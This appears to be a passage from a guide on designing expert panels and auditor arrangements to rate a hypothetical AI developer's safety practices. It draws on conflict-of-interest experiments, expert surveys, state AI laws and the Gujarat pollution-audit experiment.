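The agents' valuations remained far apart, averaging $17.6 million for sellers' agents and $9.8 million for buyers' agents. The gap equals about 1.2 standard deviations of the agents' valuations, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the professors'.

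The experimenters also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat fee of $9. The others received $3 plus either a payment that rose with the client's gains or the chance of future business from the client. The form of pay made no detectable difference to the private valuations, so even agents whose pay didn't depend on the price leaned towards their client. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

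In an experiment with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee, and the gap was still $5.2 million. Agents who never met their clients favored them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The agents were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', 57% took it, but only 25% were that close.

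These volunteers were mostly young people who had answered newspaper advertisements and flyers, and the $3 reward was small. Moore and colleagues also studied 139 auditors from a large accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

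That effect is smaller, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but a single line in the instructions produced it, with no real client or fee. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". An auditor with a real client has stronger reasons to favor that client. Changing who appoints and pays the auditor is a more direct remedy than asking for objectivity, and researchers have tried it with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

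*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the underlying process *moral seduction*, in which professionals fail to notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. One likely cause is that people read evidence differently once they know which side they are on. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, volunteers played the two sides of a lawsuit. Those who learned their side only after reading the case file disagreed less about what the judge would award than those who knew it beforehand. An organiser can therefore give academics or auditors the evidence before telling them which company it concerns. This won't work with Alder's own staff, because they already had a side when they started the job.

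### Experts from industry

Outside the laboratory, people from different kinds of organisation also give different judgements, but not always in the direction one would guess. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys in which a total of 67 experts from the United States and Europe estimated the future cost of nuclear power per kilowatt of capacity. Even after adjustment for reactor type, survey design and the assumed level of public research spending, industry experts expected costs in 2030 to be 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected them to be 14% higher.

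The industry estimates were already higher than everyone else's, so raising them on the assumption that industry talks up its own product would have widened the gap. Industry experts may have known more about what goes wrong on building sites, or they may have had an interest in high estimates, which can support a case for subsidies. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations or show who was right about 2030.

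The direction was reversed for solar power. Anadon, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*, combined five surveys with 66 experts and found that those from private companies expected lower costs than the others, although this effect was less significant than the effect of questioning experts in person. They suggest that company experts had seen prices fall first-hand, which would mean that their estimates differed because of what they knew rather than what they stood to gain. The price of a standard solar module fell by almost half between 2010 and 2013.

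The two results are a reason not to use fixed corrections, such as taking 10 points off every insider's score. Raters' stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to how much they know. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) found that private-sector experts were generally more confident than academics and public-sector experts. If Alder's staff give narrower ranges than outsiders do, they may know more or may just be more confident.

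### The 2023 survey of AI experts

In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI company staff and outsiders about safety practices for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They invited 92 experts to rate their agreement with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 51 replied. On average, company staff agreed more than any other group, which is the opposite of what we would expect if employees resisted whatever might constrain their employer.

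| Practice | AI company staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Companies scrutinise each other | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Independent researchers get access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Companies notify affected parties before release | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Companies notify the government before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

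The exceptions in the last two rows may reflect self-interest. Company staff were also less keen than everyone else on pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). Notifying the government and pausing could both delay a product, which might explain the lower scores. But company staff were more willing than others to avoid releasing a model far more capable than any existing one (0.9 against 0.4), which would also delay products. None of the differences on single practices was statistically significant.

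The overall difference was statistically significant, but it is less certain than the test suggests. Schuett and colleagues treated each rating as if it came from a different person, when each person gave about 45 on average. The groups had only 25, 13 and 13 members, so a few enthusiastic people at the companies could have produced much of the gap.

Company staff might also agree with the practices without giving anything up. Schuett and colleagues took some of the 50 practices from what the companies already did or planned to do, and they suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement in every group. It is easy to support "third-party model audits" before anyone has named the auditor or the date. The company respondents were also not typical employees, because the researchers chose people with a record of work on safety and governance. Finally, the survey asked respondents what companies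 should do, not how well their own employers were doing it, so an Alder engineer could give every practice a 2 and still overrate Alder by 20 points.

The survey is more than three years old, and these companies had far less revenue and few legal duties on safety at the time. Still, it gives reason to doubt that AI company staff hold lower standards than outsiders. They could even judge other companies more strictly because they know what each practice involves, and they were the group most in favour of companies scrutinising each other.

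### Why disclosure is not enough

Journals, courts and company boards commonly deal with conflicts of interest by having people declare them, so that the audience can adjust for possible bias. This works only if declaring an interest doesn't change what the rater says and the audience knows roughly how much to adjust.

In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look, with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was high than when it was accurate. Those who had to disclose this interest gave higher figures than those who did not disclose it. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the increase.

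*Conflicts of Interest*, a research review by the business ethics organisation Ethical Systems, gives two explanations for disclosure's shortcomings: advisers who have issued a warning feel free to exaggerate, and a number sticks in the mind even when the audience has good reason to distrust it. It adds that the problem affects well-meaning professionals too. Cain examined these shortcomings further in his doctoral thesis.

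Other researchers have disputed how general the perverse effect is. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters ran a related experiment and reported the result in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Even on their account, disclosure does not reduce the bias.

The effect of disclosure on Alder's rating depends on how much readers discount the score and how much more the rater exaggerates after disclosing. The employee whose unbiased score would be 65 writes 80, so readers who don't know about his shares end up 15 points too high. If he declares the shares and readers subtract 10 points, they arrive at 70, which is only 5 points too high. But if declaring the shares makes him feel free to write 92, the same discount leaves readers at 82, which is 17 points too high and worse than if he had declared nothing. Disclosure helps only when the readers' discount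 is larger than the extra exaggeration, and readers of a published rating can't check whether it is.

The employee can't reliably say how much his interest biases his rating. If he is like the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments, he would admit to some bias but estimate it at a fraction of its real size. A declaration of interest is therefore more useful to the organiser, who can compare many raters with and without the same tie, than to a reader looking at one score.

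### Composing the panel

The organiser should first work out what evidence each criterion needs. For Alder's testing before release, current and former staff can say whether the tests ran for long enough and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. Auditors and academics can judge whether the tests were well designed. Users and affected groups know which faults the tests missed. People should score only the criteria they have evidence on, so users would not score Alder's protection against theft, however many of them are on the panel.

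The panel's score also depends on how many people come from each group. If Alder's staff are the easiest to recruit, a panel of twelve might have eight insiders, two auditors, one user and one member of an affected group. With each group's average from before, the panel's score would be (8 × 80 + 2 × 70 + 60 + 35) / 12 = 72.9. With three people from each group, it would be 61.25, almost 12 points lower, even though the group averages are the same.

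Balancing opposed interests prevents one side from dominating in this way, but it does not guarantee the right answer. If interest adds 20 points to the insiders' scores and takes 25 off the affected groups', as in one of the two earlier explanations of Alder's averages, the biases of five insiders and four affected people would cancel out, since 5 × 20 = 4 × 25. But if the other explanation is right and the insiders know more, adding affected people for balance pulls the score away from the truth. The stronger argument for balance is that a panel with both groups will probably have more complete evidence than a panel of neutral people, who have less motivation to look for it. Alder's staff have a reason to point out every test the company ran, and campaigners have a reason to look for the ones it skipped.

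Raters within each group should also differ in what they know and stand to gain. Six insiders from the testing team would see the company from the same position and have much the same interest in the result. A better six would include someone from security, someone from sales, someone who argued against a launch, and two people who left the company for different reasons. Some people have knowledge the panel needs but too direct a stake to score the company themselves. For example, the head of testing, whose bonus might depend on the result, can give evidence to the panel without being a member.

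Raters should declare their ties before they see the evidence. An organiser who asks only after the scores are in will be tempted to look hardest for ties among the raters whose scores are inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's survey question about evaluators' financial ties also covers governance roles and commercial dependence. Individual raters should also declare past employment, job applications, lawsuits, research funding, and public positions or campaigns that the rating could help.

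The organiser should also write down in advance which way each tie will probably push the score. The nuclear cost estimates show how easily such a guess can be wrong, and readers can later check a written guess against the data. The record should include everyone who declined to take part. In the 2023 survey, 41 of the 92 invited experts did not reply, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that those who did may differ from the rest. If most of the people who refuse to rate Alder are former employees, readers should know that before they see the average.

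## Writing questions whose answers can be checked

Panel members who agree on every fact about Alder can still give different answers to the question "Is Alder's testing adequate?" An engineer may say yes because outside specialists spent three weeks testing the latest model. A member of an affected group may say no because she thinks a chatbot should not go to teenagers while testers are still finding dangerous answers. "Adequate" could refer to what Alder has done, what it will do next, how it would act under pressure, or how much risk people should accept, so the organiser needs to ask a separate question about each.

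### Four questions in place of one

| Kind | Full question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Did people whom Alder does not employ test its current model for dangerous uses for at least ten working days before release? | Access records that Alder shows to an auditor |
| Forecast | By the day Alder releases its first new model of 2027, will it publish a description of a fault that outside testers found and that led it to change the model? | A copy of Alder's website that the organiser saves on release day. The question lapses if Alder releases nothing by 31 December 2027 |
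| Conditional forecast | If outside testers tell Alder before that release that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, will Alder hold it back until they have checked a fix? | The testers' dated reports, which an auditor reads by 31 January 2028. The question lapses if they report no such thing |
| Value | Assume that another month of testing would cut the number of users whom the model seriously harms in its first year from 20 to 10. Should Alder delay the release by a month? | Nothing |

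Most raters still have to answer a question about the present with a probability, because few have seen the access records. The engineer might say 95% and a user 50%, and the auditor's check would show whether each estimate was too high or too low.

The conditional forecast covers the behaviour that readers probably care about most, but often it can't be checked because its condition isn't met. If testers have a 10% chance of making such a finding about any one model, an organiser who asks the question about 20 models can expect about two answers. Readers can also easily mistake the forecast for a claim about cause and effect. For example, raters may expect more accidents if Alder doubles its testing time only because they think Alder would do so when a model looked unusually dangerous.

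The value question gives the figures of 20 and 10 so that everyone answers from the same facts. Without them, someone who thinks extra testing finds very little would oppose the delay for a factual reason, and the organiser would mistake this for a difference in values. No later event can prove either answer wrong. Alder's staff have no special expertise on this question, and people who might be among the 20 arguably have a better claim to decide. Interests can still affect the answers, since employees who own shares could lose money from a delay. The organiser should publish the answers by group and keep them separate from the facts. How much weight each set of values should get is a matter for the final rating.

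Separate questions also help explain the 45-point gap between Alder's insiders and the affected groups. If both groups give the outside testing a 90% probability and make similar forecasts, but disagree about the month's delay, most of the gap probably comes from values. If the affected groups give the outside testing only 20%, at least part of the disagreement is about a fact the auditor can check.

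### A probability disguised as a grade

Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, including an E, and 21 indicators, which are narrower questions that help graders apply the criteria. The criteria combine different kinds of question, as the last column of the table shows.

| Criterion | What graders judge | Indicators | Kind of question |
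|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptable | 3 | Conditional forecast and value |
| Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | 4 | Fact and value |
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | 3 | Fact and forecast |
| Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them | 4 | Forecast |
| Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have enough resources and freedom | 2 | Fact and value |
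| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | 3 | Fact |
| External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | 2 | Fact |

For compliance, graders judge how likely the company is to "comply with the commitments in the framework", but they can't give a probability under the rubric. A grade of C means that the framework satisfies the core aspects of the criterion, has notable room for improvement and shows a level of effort just short of what the stakes require. This definition doesn't correspond to any probability, and it describes the framework even though the criterion is about the company.

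The four indicators are further from the original question. They cover whether someone is clearly responsible for implementing the framework, whether staff have incentives to comply, whether the company monitors them, and whether someone oversees the work. All four describe how the company is organised now. They are useful evidence for a forecast, but a company could meet all four and still break a promise when a competitor releases a better model.

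"Comply with the commitments" is ambiguous too. Suppose Alder's framework contains ten commitments, and two graders both think that each has a 95% chance of being kept, independently of the others. One grader has a typical commitment in mind and thinks of 95%. The other has all ten in mind and thinks of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. They would give different grades without disagreeing about anything. (In practice broken promises tend to come together, so the chance that Alder keeps all ten would be higher than 60%.)

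A better version names one commitment, one version of the framework and one way of settling the matter:

> Alder's framework, as published on 1 December 2026, requires the company to finish its biological-weapons tests before it releases a model. What is the probability, as a percentage, that Alder will finish these tests before it releases its first new model of 2027? An auditor will compare the dated test records with the release date. The question is void if Alder releases no new model in 2027.

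The organiser can ask the same thing about each important commitment and turn the four indicators into factual questions for Alder's staff. For example, "Can you name the person responsible for implementing the framework?" is quick to answer and easy to check.

Credibility needs similar treatment. To judge whether the framework would keep risk to an acceptable level, raters must both predict what would happen and decide how much risk is acceptable. Alaga and colleagues note that no universal standard exists for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own. An organiser could ask raters for the chance of a stated harm if Alder follows the framework, and then ask separately what chance they would accept.

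Alaga and colleagues list six limitations of their grading rubric. They say that the criteria differ in importance, the middle grades are hard to tell apart, abstract criteria are hard to measure objectively, few people have the expertise to apply them, the list of criteria is probably incomplete, and a company can learn from a poor grade what to improve but not how. They also advise against a single overall grade. If A is worth 5 and F is worth 0, a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria would average 25 / 7 = 3.6, between a C and a B, although following it might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

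The rewritten questions solve only some of these problems. They require more work, and Alaga and colleagues had already decided that grading all 21 indicators would often take too long. An organiser could keep the seven grades and write checkable questions for the two or three criteria on which raters disagree most.

### Scales that describe behaviour

If a grade or score is still necessary, it helps to tie each level to something a rater could observe. Stelling and colleagues describe seven levels between 0% and 100%, with small steps near the ends to separate silence from a passing mention. But 25% means "partially addressed with limited information" and 50% means "moderately addressed with decent information", and they admit that the boundary is not always sharp. Their checklist for each criterion does more to keep scores consistent, because two people can usually agree on whether a framework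 states a maximum acceptable risk.

For Alder's testing of one kind of harm, a scale might look like this, with each level including everything below it:

| Score | Before the release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alder ran no tests for this harm |
| 25 | Alder ran automated tests |
| 50 | Alder's own specialists also spent ten days trying to get harmful answers |
| 75 | Outside specialists did the same |
| 100 | Outside specialists also checked the fix for every serious fault they had found |
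| Cannot tell | The rater has not seen enough evidence to choose |

Such a scale still contains value judgements. Someone might think that three days of outside testing are worth more than ten days of testing by staff, and this order of levels does not reflect that view. The organiser should let several groups comment on the levels before anyone uses them.

"Cannot tell" has to be a separate answer, because people with no evidence otherwise tend to choose a score near the middle. Suppose ten users score Alder, and the four who have relevant evidence say 20. If the other six choose 50, the average becomes (4 × 20 + 6 × 50) / 10 = 38. With a separate answer, the average stays at 20, and readers learn that it rests on four people. Nervous staff can also use "cannot tell" to avoid criticising their employer, so it should come with a short follow-up question on whether the rater saw no evidence,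 saw conflicting evidence or may not discuss what they saw. It would be informative if many of Alder's staff said they may not discuss it.

For quantities, a range is better than one number. The organiser can ask how many working days outside testers had with the current model, and request the rater's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The rater sees a 5% chance that the truth is below the first figure and a 5% chance that it is above the third, and the second is their middle estimate. An engineer might answer 10, 12 and 15, and a user 0, 12 and 60. Their middle estimates are the same, but the engineer claims to know far more. Over 20 such questions, the truth should fall inside a well-calibrated rater's ranges about 18 times.

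A yes-or-no event needs only one probability. If a rater puts the chance of a delay "between 40% and 70%", the range adds nothing that can be checked, because the launch will either be delayed or not. A score on the scale above can have a range, provided the organiser defines what the range estimates, such as the score an auditor with full access would give.

### When evidence is missing

Suppose a panel looks for ten good practices at Alder, finds public evidence of six, and finds nothing either way about the other four. Alder scores 60 if the panel counts missing evidence as bad practice, and 100 if it ignores those four. The panel would overstate what it knows by reporting either number, because the evidence shows only that the true score is between 60 and 100.

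Counting missing evidence as failure treats secrecy as poor practice. Some secrecy is legitimate, since publishing detailed defences against theft might weaken them. But ignoring missing evidence would reward a company for hiding its worst practices.

The organiser can avoid both errors by publishing the range from 60 to 100 and the share of practices with evidence (here 60%), and by rating Alder's openness separately. A rater who finds the silence suspicious, perhaps because every competitor has published the same information, can give a low probability that Alder follows the four practices. That estimate is specific to Alder and a later audit could check it, whereas an automatic zero would apply to every silent company.

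A zero for missing information is right when the rating measures openness, as in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stelling and colleagues also give zeros for practices that a company doesn't mention. This is defensible because they chose practices that they think companies should document publicly, though they accept that it may underrate a company with strong internal practices and little documentation. It is a mistake, however, to take such a 0% to mean that the company does nothing.

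### Seed questions about the company itself

Seed questions measure a rater's accuracy using answers the organiser knows or will soon know. They should be about Alder, and the answers should make the company look good or bad. An Alder employee has no reason to shade a forecast about a competitor's release date, so he could forecast the whole industry well and still be too kind to Alder.

Some questions can be about facts that are already established but that raters are unlikely to know. For instance, if an auditor has found that Alder fixed 7 of the 12 serious faults that outside testers reported last year, the organiser can ask each rater to estimate a range for the number fixed before publishing it. Raters can also forecast outcomes that will be known within a few months. The organiser should get Alder's permission to use any unpublished fact, and shouldn't ask employees questions that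 they could answer well only by breaching a duty of confidence.

A yes should reflect well on Alder for about half the questions and badly for the other half. Suppose there are ten of each, and the correct answer is yes for six of the flattering questions and four of the unflattering ones. A loyal engineer gives yes an average probability of 80% on the flattering questions and 20% on the unflattering ones, so she is 20 points too high on the first set and 20 points too low on the second. Another rater, who says yes too readily, gives 80% and 60%, and is 20 points too high on both. If all the questions were flattering, the two raters would look the same. Only the engineer's errors suggest loyalty, though honest optimism about Alder could also produce them.

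Questions that everyone finds easy don't help, and a handful of good ones isn't enough. If a well-calibrated rater gives 70% to each of ten independent claims, the share that prove true will typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points through chance alone. With 40 claims, the difference is about 7 points. Claims about the same launch are not independent, since one delay could decide five of them, so it is better to draw questions from different teams and months.

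Raters should not be able to identify the seed questions, or they could answer those honestly and bias their answers to the rest. This is hard to achieve completely, because raters can tell that a forecast with a date will be checked. Including questions about facts that an auditor may or may not check makes the seed questions harder to identify.

### Public records that can settle a question

New laws have made some answers easier to find, but only somewhat. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its stricter duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. If the stricter duties apply to Alder, raters can tell from the law where to look for several answers.

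| Record | What California requires of large developers | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, comply with it, review it yearly, and publish any major change with reasons within 30 days | Yes |
| Transparency report, often part of a model's system card | Publish it by release, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Yes, with redactions |
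| Incident report | Send it to the state within 15 days of discovery, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Assessment of risk from internal use | Send the state a summary, normally every three months | No |

A rater can check whether Alder reported any outside testing by reading its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. If a developer redacts something, the law requires it to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A smaller developer needs to publish only basic details, such as the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses.

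Outsiders cannot check a claim such as "Alder will report its next serious incident within the legal deadline." Developers submit incident reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page of the state emergency office that receives them, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report, but only with anonymous, combined figures. Unless the office had reviewed no incidents at all, outsiders could not tell from the total whether any were Alder's.

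The legal definition is also narrow. The theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so Alder could suffer a serious break-in and not have to report it. For most questions about incidents, the organiser will need Alder to show an auditor its internal log.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so descriptions of the earlier version may be out of date. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires much the same public documents as California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. These reports are also exempt from disclosure, and the first yearly summary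 is not due until 2028. The public record could grow, because a clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state office consider further publication requirements, including on what follows an incident.

Developers can show compliance with part of the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. It is easy to establish whether Alder has signed, and the Future of Life Institute already tracks this for the companies it rates. But a document sent to a regulator helps an outside organiser only if the regulator or the company publishes it. An organiser should look up the current rules when writing each question and name the exact document that will settle it.

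### Questions that go wrong

A company can get a good answer to some questions just by publishing a document. "Will Alder publish a transparency report with its next model?" was worth asking before California's SB 53 required one, since xAI released Grok 4 without the document it had promised. Now nearly every rater will say yes, and a few thin pages could prove them right. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the law "very light-touch" and says it focuses on transparency. The organiser should therefore ask about something that the law does not guarantee and that is hard to fake, such as whether outside testers confirmed a fix. Alder could even game the earlier forecast about publishing a fault by announcing a trivial one.

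A company can also change the promise instead of its conduct. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. With the thresholds removed, a yes to "Will xAI comply with its framework?" would have been easier to achieve without any improvement in safety. The rewritten question about Alder therefore refers to the framework as it stood on a particular date.

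The most important questions often can't be answered until long after the rating is due. An organiser might want to know, for example, whether an Alder model will contribute to more than 50 deaths within ten years. Rare events are also poor tests of a rater. Even if the true chance were 10%, there would be no such event nine times out of ten, and the organiser would learn very little about whether a rater who said 1% was worse than one who said 10%. Other signs, such as whether Alder fixes a reported fault within 30 days, can be checked sooner. But a company that is good at fixing small faults may still be badly prepared for a catastrophe, so these signs can't fully replace the question about deaths.

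Finally, a rater may control the outcome. If Alder's head of testing says there is a 90% chance that the tests will finish by 1 March, she can make herself right by cutting them short. A campaigner who predicts a lawsuit can file one. Their success would show power rather than good judgement, and the question about Alder's tests would have made the testing worse. Raters should not forecast decisions that they make or strongly influence, but they can still answer questions about the past.

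Alder has the same power over many of the answers, and its employees on the panel will have seen the questions. If it knows which ten commitments the auditor will check, it can keep those ten and neglect the rest. The organiser can write 40 questions, collect answers to all of them, and draw the auditor's ten at random only after the deadline.

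## Appointing and paying auditors

An auditor who reads Alder's records can settle many of the questions above, such as whether outside testers had ten working days with the latest model. But Alder may have chosen the auditor and agreed the fee, and may soon decide whether to hire the same firm next year, so the auditor can lose money by reporting problems it finds in the records.

Suppose the audit firm expects $1 million in future profit if it keeps Alder as a client, and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping it after a favourable report and a 50% chance after a critical one. The critical report then costs the firm (0.9 − 0.5) × $1 million = $400,000 on average, even if this year's fee is the same either way. The threat of a fine for a false report could outweigh that loss, but if someone checks only one report in five, the fine would have to exceed $400,000 / 0.2 = $2 million, assuming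 a check always exposes the falsehood.

The auditor may also want a reputation for leniency, since other developers will hear which firms are easy to deal with. Price competition makes the problem worse, because a company that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay for careful testing, so a firm that skips the tests can undercut one that runs them. An auditor might also favour Alder without calculating what it stands to gain. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee.

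### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The formal safeguards looked strong. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

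Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, which also suggests that the reports were unreliable. Some auditors probably took no samples at all.

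The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in the audit years 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. Most of the plants were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and at the same spots in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the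 next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants still under the old rules, whose auditors had not known this could happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

| Finding | Old rules | New rules |
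|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' "within the limit" readings over the repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| How far auditors' readings fell below the repeat checks on average, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The particulates in the table are soot and dust from the plants' boilers, and the legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants above that limit, while the repeat checks found 59% above it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The repeat readings did not bunch there, so the pattern can't be explained by plants spending only as much on cleaning as the law requires. The repeat checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, presumably because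 auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure anything.

Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The same firms were more honest when the plant had not chosen them and someone might check their work, so better auditors were not the reason for the drop. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the two years, firms working under both reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new rules.

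About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The improvement came mainly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had broken pollution limits before.

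However, the share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit of Alder may similarly change little if nobody acts on what it finds.

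### Which measures deserve the credit

The experiment shows that the measures worked as a package, but not how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks each contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each measure separately and doubted that some would work alone. Paying fixed fees from a pool does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and the fee has to cover the tests for random assignment to do much.

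The evidence for accuracy pay is better because it began a year after the other reforms. Reported pollution under the new rules drifted down during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus raised reported pollution, but nobody randomised its timing, and other changes at the new year could have contributed. For example, the number of audit firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27.

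The repeat checks alone may also have improved accuracy. Auditors still working under the old rules reported more accurately when someone had recently checked one of their plants, though the researchers call this evidence tentative. Higher income alone did not make auditors honest. Firms that earned more under the new rules still slanted their reports on their other plants.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant, though they say these figures depend on strong assumptions. They followed the reform for only two years and warn that the checkers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. Pollution is also much easier to audit than AI safety, since a second laboratory can measure the same smoke and compare it with a legal limit.

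Credit ratings are closer to an assessment of Alder because they require more judgement, and the rated company often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. If one agency were simply stricter, that could explain a constant gap but not one that grew with the business at stake. Still, companies that bring an agency more business may differ in other ways, such as how much private information they share with it.

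### Who appoints and pays AI auditors

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires outside audits of AI developers, on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes this audit requirement as the only one in American AI law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers only to describe how they use third parties (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

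The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, name everyone who worked on the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

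The law rules out the most obvious ways to buy a good report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same conditions. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whom to hire the following year. In the example above, the whole $400,000 came from future work, so a ban on conditional fees would not affect it. The audit provisions also don't limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, whereas even Gujarat's old system set a maximum of three years.

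The state would also find it hard to repeat the auditor's work. The developer publishes a redacted report and sends the state the same version. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to an unredacted copy, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys the model and for five years after that.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that California's bill to regulate AI auditors became law on 9 September 2026. The state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register. An auditor must turn down work if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

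Judging by its official summary, the law does not itself require developers to commission audits. A 2025 version that the California State Assembly analysed covered only audits that another state law required. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report on Alder on Friday and apply to work there on Monday, unless another tie broke the general rule on independence.

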